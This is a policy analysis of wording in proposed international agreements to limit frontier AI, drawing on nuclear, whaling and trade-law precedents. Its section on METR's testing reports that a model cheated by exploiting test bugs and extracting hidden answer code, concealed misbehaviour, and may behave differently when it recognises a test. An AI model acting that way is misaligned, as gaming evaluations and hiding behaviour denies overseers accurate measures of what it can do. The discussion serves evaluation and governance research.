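Whether the system counts as beneficial can also depend on when it is judged. Before the release, people may not know which group they will end up in. If everyone has an equal chance of being in each group, everyone can expect an average gain of about 27, so the system looks good for all of them. After the release, a third of them have lost 30. A licensing official has to decide based on the forecast, while a court hearing the translators' complaint would see the result.

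### "Peaceful purposes" in nuclear law

Nuclear law is the closest precedent, because for decades it relied on a similar phrase that also described an aim. Article IV of the NPT protects every member's right to use nuclear energy "for peaceful purposes" but doesn't define the phrase. Some engineers in the 1960s hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions, and regarded this use as peaceful.

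The NPT deals with that case without defining "peaceful". Article II bars states without nuclear weapons from acquiring nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices", whatever the purpose. Article IV protects peaceful uses only if they conform to that ban. In return for giving up the devices, these states are promised the benefits of peaceful explosions, such as a new harbour, under international observation (Article V).

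India never joined the NPT, so its obligations depended on what it had promised its suppliers. Canada had provided a research reactor called CIRUS, and the United States had agreed in 1956 to supply heavy water, which the reactor needed to run. An American diplomat reported in a cable that India had agreed to use the water only for research into, and use of, atomic energy "for peaceful purposes" (Schneider, 1974, *Indian Nuclear Explosion*). In 1970 the Americans told India that they did not regard nuclear explosives as peaceful, whatever their intended use. India disagreed, and documents described by the National Security Archive show that it insisted on being free to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose, including explosions.

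On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device underground and called the explosion peaceful. According to the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, a campaign group, India later admitted that the plutonium came from the CIRUS reactor but denied breaking its agreement with Canada. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) calls this cheating and reports that India now admits it was testing a weapon design. If so, the test was not peaceful even on India's own reading. Schneider, writing on the day of the explosion, found "no dissimulation" about India's plans, because officials had said publicly that they were studying peaceful explosives.

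*Unfinished Business*, a history of the later test-ban talks by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, explains that a device for a peaceful explosion is essentially indistinguishable from a bomb, so inspecting the device would not have settled the matter. Because the phrase was undefined, India could obtain the materials, carry out the test and deny that it had broken its word. A definition excluding explosives would have removed the excuse but might not have prevented the test, since the controls on the reactor were minimal. A month after the test, Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy", according to the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1974).

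Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India. The phrase then meant more in practice, since a supplier no longer accepted an explosion as peaceful just because the buyer called it that. But the legal argument continued. The Wisconsin Project's *Stopping the Indian Bomb* argued that India was still bound by its promise to Canada, and that its promise to the United States also still covered most of CIRUS's plutonium. It estimated that only about one nineteenth of the American heavy water had leaked and needed replacing over 23 years.

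### From a purpose to a ban on the object

Governments faced the question again when they negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in Geneva between 1994 and 1996. China wanted an exception for peaceful explosions. The United States and the Soviet Union had already abandoned their own programs, which had harmed the environment and brought few if any economic benefits. China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued that a populous developing country short of energy and minerals could not permanently give up a potentially useful technology.

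China proposed to limit the exception to the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. According to UNIDIR, India then suggested adding states that had already "conducted a peaceful nuclear explosion". India had claimed this about its 1974 test, so the wording could have qualified it for further explosions and would have given it some of the status it wanted.

Iran proposed a compromise under which a state could apply to carry out an explosion if it demonstrated "real benefit" for purely peaceful purposes and four fifths of the members agreed. Several governments liked the idea because they thought nobody would ever meet the conditions. Opponents pointed out that weapons laboratories could use the exception to justify years of research into devices that might meet the conditions. An exception can therefore have large effects even if no one ever qualifies for it. Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan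 and Mexico led a growing group of states against the proposal.

The treaty's final text bans every nuclear explosion, whatever its stated purpose. According to *Article VIII*, an American commentary from the Federation of American Scientists, a conference ten years after the treaty enters into force must reconsider peaceful explosions if any member asks. The conference can permit them only by consensus, and members would then have to amend the treaty in a way that rules out any military benefit. The United States does not expect that to be possible. The ten-year period has not begun, because the treaty has not entered into force.

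The negotiators dealt with the problem of defining "peaceful" by banning all nuclear explosions, whatever their purpose. Drafters of an AI treaty could ban a type of system in the same way, and they have a similar reason to, because a model that designs medicines may also design poisons. But nuclear explosions were a poor way to dig harbours, so little benefit was lost by banning them, and a ban on a type of AI system could prevent far more good. An AI model also remains usable, unlike an explosion, so somebody else can use it for a bad purpose years after its developer trained it for a good one.

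### Whether to keep the word

Supporters of the word "beneficial" can cite the NPT, under which states that gave up nuclear weapons kept a right to nuclear energy and were promised help with it. Countries with no AI industry may want something similar before they agree never to build the most powerful systems. Cass-Beggs and colleagues think governments and companies are more likely to accept and honour a promise to redistribute the gains from AI if they make it before those gains arrive. They add that everybody should benefit from AI because its worst risks threaten everybody. China's long campaign to allow peaceful nuclear explosions shows that a state may hold up a treaty even over benefits that hardly exist.

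These states want access, which the word "beneficial" doesn't provide. Even Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had rules on price and recipients, was worth little once the Americans and Soviets had given up peaceful nuclear explosions, but the states that had accepted it were still bound by Article II not to acquire nuclear weapons. "Distributed globally" is a weaker promise than Article V. A defender of vague wording could reply that a detailed clause would frighten off the rich countries that would have to pay, and that states can settle the amounts in a later protocol. That is a fair reply if the protocol follows soon, but otherwise the poorer countries will have to negotiate it after giving up their strongest leverage, which is their agreement to join the treaty.

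The case for dropping "beneficial" is that "safe" and a rule on distribution can replace it. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international authority that would inspect the most powerful systems and "test for compliance with safety standards", but it did not propose a test of benefit. Engineers already consider benefits when they decide how much risk is tolerable, so a separate test of benefit could count the same benefits twice. In the translation example, a safety test would deal with dangerous mistakes, and a distribution rule could make A pay C.

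But some systems are safe and still do no good. Software that helps landlords agree to raise rents injures nobody in the engineering sense, and taxing its profits would not make it worth having. A requirement that systems be beneficial would exclude it. A law against price-fixing would also exclude it, without requiring the maker of a chess program to convince an official that the program is needed.

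Medicine provides a better argument for using the word "beneficial". Regulators normally require evidence that a new drug works before a company may sell it. They can do so because they have made the four choices. They consider patients with a particular disease and compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. They accept that side effects will harm some patients if the drug helps enough others. They judge the drug by trials before approval and can withdraw it if later results are bad. A drafter could write a similar test for an AI system that detects tumours, but a general-purpose model has no single use to test and no obvious alternative to compare it with.

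## "Scientific evaluation" and "scientific consensus"

A drafter who can't define "safe" may leave the question to scientists by permitting a system once it has passed a "scientific evaluation" or once there is "scientific consensus" about it. Either phrase can mean that somebody tested the system by sound methods, that the system is safe, or that scientists agree it is safe.

A model can be soundly evaluated, judged safe by scientific consensus, or actually safe without being the other two. Suppose researchers give 200 novices a new model and another 200 only a search engine, and both groups do equally badly at planning how to grow a dangerous virus. The study may be flawless, but the model could still help a trained virologist or break into a power company's network. If 1,000 scientists read the study and call the model safe, their consensus still rests on that one study. A model that nobody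 has tested may also be safe.

### What scientists would have to establish

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists have reached "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". More than 71,000 people have signed it, and the early signatories ranged from Prince Harry and Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The statement does not specify how broad the consensus must be, whose opinions count, or who announces that it has been reached.

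The words "will be done" make the condition harder to meet than "can be done" would. A scientist might know a safe method and still doubt that companies in a hurry would use it. To join the consensus, she would have to predict how companies will behave, and computer scientists have no special expertise in that.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The Existential Risk Observatory, the group behind the proposal, describes it as a plan to pause AI when AI safety institutes find that its risks have become unacceptable. These institutes are mostly government bodies that test advanced models, and the treaty would rely on their findings without requiring agreement among scientists in general. They would set a limit on training compute and evaluate every model above it during development, with access to the model's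 inner workings. If they found an unacceptable risk, member states would have to make sure that development stopped.

The institutes would decide whether a system is safe and, because the proposal sets no limit, how much risk is acceptable. They could require developers to show that risks stay below a numerical limit. Scholefield and colleagues mention the American nuclear regulator's goal of less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

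The proposal leaves a gap between two of its conditions. The institutes should be "convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, but states have to pause development only if the institutes determine that it does pose one. An institute with inconclusive results could not reach either conclusion. This would probably happen often, because testing methods are immature. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's admission that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as "safe". They also do not specify what happens if the British institute wants a pause and the American one does not.

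*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes that states halt progress towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), defined as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. One possible condition for lifting the restrictions is "an established consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods". Others include a research field with a record, over several years, of solving alignment problems, and strong controls on misuse. The paper leaves the details open.

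Scientists would have to reach this consensus before anyone had tried the methods on a superintelligence, because the agreement would forbid building one. Engineers do something similar when they approve a bridge longer than any before it, but they have a well-tested theory of how steel behaves under load. Alignment researchers would have results from weaker models and would need to agree on how far those results apply to a superintelligence.

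Scher and colleagues also use the word "consensus" loosely. They write that there is a "broad consensus" in the field that misaligned AI poses a significant threat, based partly on a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. The rest gave a lower figure, but someone who expects a 5 per cent chance of disaster may well consider it a significant threat. The survey is therefore compatible with their claim but does not establish it. A company that wanted the restrictions lifted could ask for an equally loose reading of "consensus" about alignment methods.

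### Whales killed for science

A rule can rely on science only if someone can tell research from other activities called research. Judges had to make this distinction when Australia sued Japan over whaling.

The 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research" but does not define the phrase. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling. Japan objected but later withdrew its objection (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2014). The following season, it began a research programme in the Antarctic that killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years.

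In 2005 Japan replaced this programme with a larger one, JARPA II. Japan planned to kill about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales a year, with no end date. JARPA II started a year before the Commission's Scientific Committee finished reviewing the old programme. The committee could comment on permits but not refuse them, and when its members disagreed, it generally avoided adopting the majority's view.

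Australia sued Japan in 2010, arguing that Japan's whaling programme was commercial whaling in disguise. The International Court of Justice gave its judgment, *Whaling in the Antarctic*, on 31 March 2014. The parties disputed, among other things, who decides what counts as research. Japan argued that the government issuing the permit decides, and that judges could intervene only if its decision was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or in bad faith. Near the end of the hearings, Japan accepted that the decision had to be objectively reasonable. The Court held that the purpose of a hunt "cannot depend simply on that State's perception".

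The other dispute was over what "scientific research" means. Australia proposed four criteria, mostly taken from one of its expert witnesses:

- defined and achievable objectives that aim to contribute knowledge important for conserving and managing whales
- appropriate methods, with killing only where nothing else would work
- peer review
- no harm to whale stocks

Japan offered no definition of its own and replied that an expert's views can't determine what a treaty means. The Court rejected the criteria because they mostly described what the expert considered well-conceived research, and a badly designed study may still be research. The Court also declined to write its own definition.

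The judges instead asked whether the programme involved scientific research and, if so, whether its design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. The International Court of Justice's summary lists what judges may look at, including the scale of the killing, how the government chose its sample sizes, whether the actual catch matched the target, and what the scientists published. The judges did not assess whether the objectives were important or whether the design was the best available. Officials could also have other motives, such as keeping whalers in work, as long as the research alone justified the number of whales killed.

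The programme failed this test on its details. The Court accepted that scientists could get some of the data only from dead whales, but it found no evidence that Japan had studied whether it could kill fewer whales and rely more on methods such as biopsies. Catches also fell far short of the plan. According to the judgment, Japan killed 853 minke whales in the first season but only 103 in 2012–13. It killed 18 fin whales in seven seasons and no humpbacks, although one of its aims was to model how the species compete. Japan partly blamed interference by anti-whaling activists but maintained that the research was still useful, which made it harder to justify its target of 850 minke whales a year. The programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales by then, and Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine whales.

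The Court concluded that the activities could "broadly be characterized as scientific research" (the Court's press release, quoted in ELAW's *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)*), but that Japan had not shown that their design and implementation were reasonable. The judges ruled by 12 votes to 4 that the permits did not qualify for the exemption. Japan had therefore broken three provisions of the whaling rules, according to the environmental news service IISD (2014), and had to end the programme.

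Japan obeyed and killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season. It then designed a new programme with a target of 333 minke whales a year, far fewer than 850 but more than its ships had caught in any of the four seasons before the judgment. In October 2015, shortly before the hunt resumed, Japan declared that it would no longer accept the Court's jurisdiction over disputes about research on marine life. In 2019 it left the convention, stopped hunting in the Antarctic and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

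A similar test could work for AI. Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above a certain size except "for purposes of scientific evaluation", and a company wants to train 20 large models to study deception. An inspector could ask why it needs 20 and not five, whether it has considered smaller models, what it has published, and whether it is selling the results. He would not need a definition of science. Good answers would show that the research was genuine, but not whether the models were safe.

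### One set of tests, three results

People who agree that a test is genuine may still disagree about how to score it. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, faced this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June to measure its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

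| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | not given |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

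Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take an expert 16 hours. It solves four honestly, fails three and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40 per cent if testers count the cheating as failure, 70 per cent if they count it as success, and 57 per cent (four out of seven) if they leave those attempts out. Its time horizon is below 16 hours at the lowest rate and above 16 hours at the other two. If the model cheats mostly on long tasks, leaving out those attempts also removes much of the evidence about long tasks, as happened to METR.

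The right way to score cheating depends on what the testers want to know. An employer wants working software, so a cheat is a failure. An official worried about cyberattacks might be more interested in the cheating than in the honest work, because finding hidden code is a skill that hackers value. If a law banned models with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be legal under METR's standard scoring method and illegal under either alternative. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the standard method also places the model behind a competitor, Claude Mythos. A law that sets such a limit should therefore also specify the scoring method.

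METR nevertheless concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be correct, but it rests on expert judgement after METR's own measurement had failed. If a law required a "scientific evaluation", a court might have to decide whether such a judgement qualified.

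OpenAI also had the right to review METR's report before publication. METR did not change its conclusions because of the review, but it warns that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information.

### When a model knows it is being tested

METR also observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the environment it was being tested in. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests. It may also hide a skill. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability probably lacks it, but one that passes may still be harmless in practice. The argument holds only if the model is trying to pass.

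METR found it partly reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported a model's cheating and concealment of misbehaviour, because this suggested OpenAI would probably notice something worse. METR would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

Some arithmetic shows why this is reasonable. Suppose that before testing a model, experts think there is a 60 per cent chance that it misbehaves openly, a 30 per cent chance that it behaves well, and a 10 per cent chance that it misbehaves only when it expects nobody to notice. If they test it and see no misbehaviour, they can rule out the open kind. The chance that the model behaves well rises from 30 to 75 per cent, but the chance that it misbehaves covertly also rises, from 10 to 25 per cent. Repeating the test, even the thousands of times needed to prove a small failure rate, won't separate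 these two possibilities, because the model would pass either way. METR thinks that an evaluation before release can't settle the matter, and that outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

### When experts may loosen the limits

If no test can show that a system is safe, states may prefer to ask experts for an overall judgement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compares this with other "relaxation conditions", his term for conditions for raising a cap on training compute. He assumes that China and the members of NATO have agreed on a cap, that some states with less advanced AI have stayed out, and that no member can shut down another's chips.

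He found little to copy in the arms-control and environmental treaties he reviewed. None specifies how its members would know that they had achieved its purpose and could end it. Most only regulate how a dissatisfied state may leave.

Finke grades the possible conditions on four qualities. A condition is accurate if members meet it only when they have dealt with the risks, even though companies will try to meet it cheaply and opponents of AI may try to prevent it from being met. It is verifiable if everyone can tell when members have met it. It preserves sovereignty if a state that changes its mind has a plausible way out. It has precedent if a similar condition has worked in earlier treaties. He considers accuracy the most important, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

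| Relaxation condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness, including expert consensus | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
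| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

These grades are one author's judgement, and they are not entirely consistent. For an agreement with no relaxation condition, he rates precedent as medium in his table but low in his text.

Expert consensus falls under "preparedness" rather than in a row of its own. Finke uses that word for everything that reduces the risk, from alignment research to protection against cyberattacks. Preparedness scores well on accuracy because it concerns the danger itself, whereas a time limit runs out whether or not AI has become safer. Experts can also take account of evidence that the drafters did not anticipate. Preparedness scores less well on verifiability because research progress is hard to establish beyond dispute. Two governments can easily disagree about whether a field has reached a consensus, but not about whether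 five years have passed.

States could reduce that doubt by appointing a council of experts and counting its votes, but they would have to decide what to ask it. Finke considers asking how likely a catastrophe such as human extinction would be over the next 25 years if development were unrestricted, which is a very broad question. As he words the rule, states would end the agreement if catastrophe were substantially less likely with it than without it, which is when they should keep it. He presumably means the reverse.

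Even with the wording corrected, governments might reject the council's answer. One government might worry most about unemployment and another about AI escaping human control, and some would accept more risk than the experts. Finke expects states to see letting the council decide as a loss of sovereignty, which would make them less willing to join.

He also considers asking the council to judge solutions to a list of specific problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The list might require a proof that a system cannot produce certain harmful outputs, a model whose outputs researchers can fully explain, or a capable model that testers cannot trick into giving dangerous answers. These questions are easier to answer but cover less of the danger. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a model's safeguards, and none got harmful answers to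 all ten test questions. When the developers opened the system to the public, several people succeeded within five days, so a council that had accepted the 3,000 hours as sufficient would have been wrong.

Finke does not choose any of these questions. He recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the relaxation conditions. These conditions would have to cover AI beyond human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change, and the member states would have to accept them. If the members could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw because of extraordinary events with four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, about four months, so that members could react if an outsider started building one.

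This plan gives experts time to learn how the limits affect safety research before they write the conditions. Its weakness is that the limits end at the deadline unless members agree to extend them, so a government that wanted them to end could reject every condition the organisation proposed and then refuse an extension. Finke's suggestion to let a smaller group of members approve the conditions would help if that government were not in the group.

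### Relying on a minority

If lifting a ban requires consensus, a few dissenting scientists may be enough to keep it in place. A related question in trade law is whether a government may restrict a product that most scientists consider safe.

The European Community had banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the United States and Canada complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). WTO rules require governments to base such food-safety measures on a risk assessment. In *EC–Hormones* (1998), the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the assessment need not reach a single conclusion or reflect the majority opinion. It reasoned that governments usually follow mainstream science, but that a responsible government may also act in good faith on a divergent opinion from qualified and respected scientists.

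Europe still lost, because its studies showed that the hormones could be dangerous in general but did not examine residues in meat from treated cattle. One scientist estimated that such meat would give about one woman in a million breast cancer. The Appellate Body gave his estimate little weight because he had not studied that particular risk. Europe kept the ban, and the United States and Canada responded with higher tariffs on European goods.

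The whaling judges had to decide whether an activity was really science, and the trade judges had to decide whether a restriction had enough scientific support. Both looked at whether the research fitted the purpose a government was using it for, without trying to establish which scientists were right. If an AI treaty followed *EC–Hormones*, a country could refuse a model that most experts considered safe, provided that the dissenters had studied the risks of that model or similar ones and not just given general warnings about AI.

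A condition of "broad scientific consensus", by contrast, depends on how many scientists agree, regardless of what they have studied. This protects the public if the dissenters are right but have not yet been able to do the research. It also means a poorly informed opponent counts as much as a specialist.

### Four experts out of five

Suppose a ban on superintelligence ends when there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely, and 80 per cent of the 1,000 AI experts in a survey think they can. But 700 of those experts work for AI developers, and 95 per cent of that group agree, compared with 45 per cent of the 300 who work elsewhere.

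Using the same data, a developer will announce that four out of five experts agree, and a critic will answer that most independent experts do not. A statistician who gives independent and non-independent experts equal weight will report 70 per cent agreement. The word "consensus" does not specify which figure an official should use.

Ignoring the company employees would be a mistake, because they know the systems best. But Scholefield and colleagues note that developers have a conflict of interest when evaluations might show that their products are dangerous. The difference between the groups doesn't prove that anyone is dishonest, since people who think a technology might kill everyone are less likely to take a job building it and more likely to leave. Independent researchers have interests too, since it may be easier to raise money for safety research when people are worried.

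A large number of people agreeing may also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If all 665 employees rely on the same confidential tests, an error in those tests could mislead all of them, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond the tests themselves.

The survey's yes-or-no question also leaves out how likely each respondent thinks a catastrophe is. Suppose the 800 who agree think the chance is one in 1,000, and the 200 who disagree think it is one in ten. The average is about 2 per cent. An official who would have accepted an 80 per cent majority might refuse to accept a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, although both numbers describe the same opinions.

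A drafter could prevent much of this by defining who counts as an expert, asking for probabilities, and requiring, say, a two-thirds majority both among experts inside the companies and among those outside. In this example, the ban would then stay in place. Two thirds is arbitrary, but everyone would know the threshold before the survey, so nobody could choose it to suit the result.

### Whether the person deciding understands

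A survey also does not explain why 165 of the 300 outside experts disagree. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose a method that would make an official find out why. They worry that decision-makers are short of time and that AI can now write safety documents that look convincing even if nobody understands them.

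Their method starts with a document called an Understanding Basis, which explains why people know enough to make a particular decision. Its writers must show that the argument is coherent and based on evidence, and that any simplifications are "true enough" for the purpose. They must also compare it with outside sources and explain any disagreement. A reviewer then checks whether the conclusion is neat only because things were left out, for instance whether dissenting experts are "represented or smoothed away". The method doesn't require consensus, but the official can't ignore those who disagree.

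The decision-maker then writes a Personal Understanding Statement, claiming that she understands the safety argument, the system, the decision and the reasons for framing it that way. She must be able to reason about each of these, explain it, predict the effects of changes, challenge it and revise it. She could be tested by being asked to defend the argument without help from AI, or to find the error in a plausible computer-generated argument. She may rely on specialists for parts she can't follow, but must say where she does so and why she trusts them. She also lists what she does not understand and says whether her decision depends on it.

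An official who used this method to judge METR's results would have to explain why the time horizon changes with how cheating is treated, and whether her decision would change with it. She could not just quote 11.3 hours. Somebody would still have to decide how much risk to accept and how much understanding is "sufficient".

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, and on the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They found that looking for gaps in understanding led them to change the safety argument and even the system's design, but they ran the trial themselves. They also devised tests for decision-makers, but no decision-maker has taken them yet.

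## Permitted uses in draft treaties to limit frontier AI

An agreement that restricts AI also has to specify what people may still do with it. Scher and colleagues at MIRI published the most detailed draft in November 2025. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which would halt progress towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing systems and build "safe and beneficial narrow AI models". Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses and leave many details to unwritten annexes, but the 15 articles are specific enough to work out who could stop a particular project.

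The draft uses all five ways of handling a term:

| Provision | How the draft handles it | What somebody still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| ASI (Article II) | Defines it in words | Whether a system could destroy humanity |
| Size of training runs (Article IV) | Sets numbers | Where one run ends and the next begins |
| Permitted training techniques (Article IV) | Promises a list | What goes on the list, which is still empty |
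| Carve-outs from the limits (Article IV) | Gives examples, then names an official | What "safe" means |
| Restricted research (Article VIII) | Defines it in words, gives examples and names a body | What counts as "general cognitive capabilities" |
| Grounds on which American or Chinese inspectors may refuse a training run (Article IV) | Says nothing | All of it |

### Superintelligence as a legal definition

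Article II defines ASI as any AI with enough superhuman cognitive ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The paper's introduction uses a different definition, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A system that was brilliant at designing and spreading pathogens but worse than humans at writing might meet only the Article II definition. If a system met the introduction's definition but ran on a computer with no network connection, whether it also met Article II's would depend on whether "could" includes what the system might do if it were connected.

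An inspector can't test for this ability by letting a system try, so the draft adds a presumption. Members must assume that training is intended to produce ASI if it exceeds the limits in Article IV and the agreement's technical body has not explicitly authorised it. An official can apply this presumption with only a count of arithmetic operations and a record of what the technical body has authorised.

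The international ban on blinding laser weapons covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Scher and colleagues considered that kind of wording too weak for ASI, because someone might build ASI by accident. Their presumption that a developer aims to build ASI therefore applies regardless of what she actually intends.

The draft's presumption could harm innocent projects. If a weather service trained a forecasting model slightly above the limit without permission, Article II would presume that it was trying to build superintelligence. Article XII lets members take "Protective Actions" against such attempts, including cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes. These actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, which should rule out a military strike on the weather service. But its government would still have to argue about what response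 was proportionate, because the draft does not say that evidence of an innocent purpose defeats the presumption.

Another reason for a treaty to define superintelligence itself is that the American government now uses the word for all AI. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official letters, announcements and reports, according to Wprost's *„Unites States”. Wpadka w porozumieniu Trumpa o superinteligencji*. He gave officials 60 days to draft a new legal definition. China has kept the old term in its official texts. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments on the same agreement. The White House announced a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese State Council announced one for "AI incidents". If the two countries banned "superintelligence" without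 defining it, an American official following the order could read the ban as covering all AI, including spam filters.

### Who can change the limits

Article III creates an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. The council, which initially consists of the United States and China, sets policy by consensus and may admit other countries. The technical body coordinates monitoring and proposes changes to technical definitions. The council appoints the technical body's head, the Director-General, for four years.

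The technical body's ordinary decisions stand unless a council member vetoes them. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the limits on training, the size of computer cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. These urgent changes lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them, so either government can end one by not approving it.

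The draft doesn't specify whether the Director-General could issue the same urgent change again on day 31. She would probably hesitate to do so against either government's wishes. The council decides by consensus, so either government could block her second term, though it could not dismiss her alone.

Article VIII also states that the technical body may redefine restricted research "in accordance with the process described in Article III", but Article III lets the body propose changes to Article VIII's definitions only if they are urgent. A researcher who wanted to challenge a new definition might first cite this drafting gap.

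### The training limits and their exceptions

Article IV allows anyone to conduct a training run below 10^22 FLOP without approval, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and bans larger ones. Scher and colleagues kept both thresholds in the version they presented at a conference in 2026.

A third limit, 10^23 FLOP, applies to post-training, meaning further training of an existing model. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, many of which anyone could download. An agreement could not recall the downloadable models, but it could limit how much people may improve them.

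Scher and colleagues use the size of a training run as a proxy for a system's abilities because nobody can confidently predict those abilities before training. They also argue that a numerical limit prevents disputes over wording. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, which left less to dispute than a ban on "excessively large" explosions would have.

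How the thresholds apply still depends on what counts as one training run. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, with approval, then puts it through 100 rounds of post-training at 9 × 10^21 FLOP each. Each round is small enough to need no approval, but together they double the model's total compute and take it past 10^24 FLOP. Article II defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, which does not settle whether to add the rounds together. An official could treat them as one run, and could also cite Article VIII, which restricts training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the thresholds.

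Under paragraph 4, the technical body may grant carve-outs for medical technology, driverless cars, tests of a model's safety and anything else "deemed safe by the Director-General". Either member of the council can veto them. A carve-out can allow a run above 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption that the technical body will approve a smaller one.

This wording leaves it unclear whether medical technology is listed because the drafters already consider it safe, or whether the Director-General must also deem each medical project safe. The difference matters less because "may" allows the technical body to refuse in either case.

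### A protein-design model at two sizes

Suppose Switzerland has joined the agreement, and a Swiss company wants to train a model that designs proteins for new medicines. The company plans to train a first version with 5 × 10^23 FLOP and a second with 3 × 10^24.

| | 5 × 10^23 FLOP | 3 × 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Legal with approval | Illegal |
| Carve-out | Optional | Essential |
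| Report to the technical body before training | Yes | Yes |
| Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors | Yes, from both | Yes, from both, if paragraph 2 applies as written |
| Who can refuse | The technical body, the United States or China | The Director-General, the technical body, the United States or China |
| Are the methods restricted research? | Depends on the methods, not the size | Depends on the methods, not the size |

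The company could not easily avoid these rules by using a small cluster. Article V requires any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s would need a year to train the first version and six years to train the second. A facility with 1,000 H100s would need about six days for the first and five weeks for the second.

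For the first version, the Swiss government has to give the technical body all the training code, supervised access to all the training data, and an estimate of the computing power required. Inspectors from the United States and China then visit the facility. Either can withhold approval or demand changes without giving a reason. If the technical body later sees "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it can pause the run until it "deems it safe" to continue. Someone therefore has to decide what is safe even when the company has stayed within the numerical limits.

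A carve-out might help less than the company expects. It would create a presumption of approval from the technical body, but paragraph 4 doesn't mention the two inspectors. If their separate right to refuse still applies, the presumption would help the company little.

The company could also save money by starting from a published protein model and training it further. The same 5 × 10^23 FLOP would then count as post-training, which the draft limits to 10^23 FLOP, so it would be illegal without a carve-out. Both methods might produce equally good medicines. A separate limit on post-training makes sense for large language models, where more training could make an already powerful model dangerous, but the draft applies it to every kind of model.

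The second version would use as much computing as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model that can write essays and software. The threshold can't distinguish between the two models, so the distinction depends on the carve-out. The company would say that its model is medical technology. If it also wanted to use the model to design enzymes for washing powder, it would have to rely on "other activities deemed safe".

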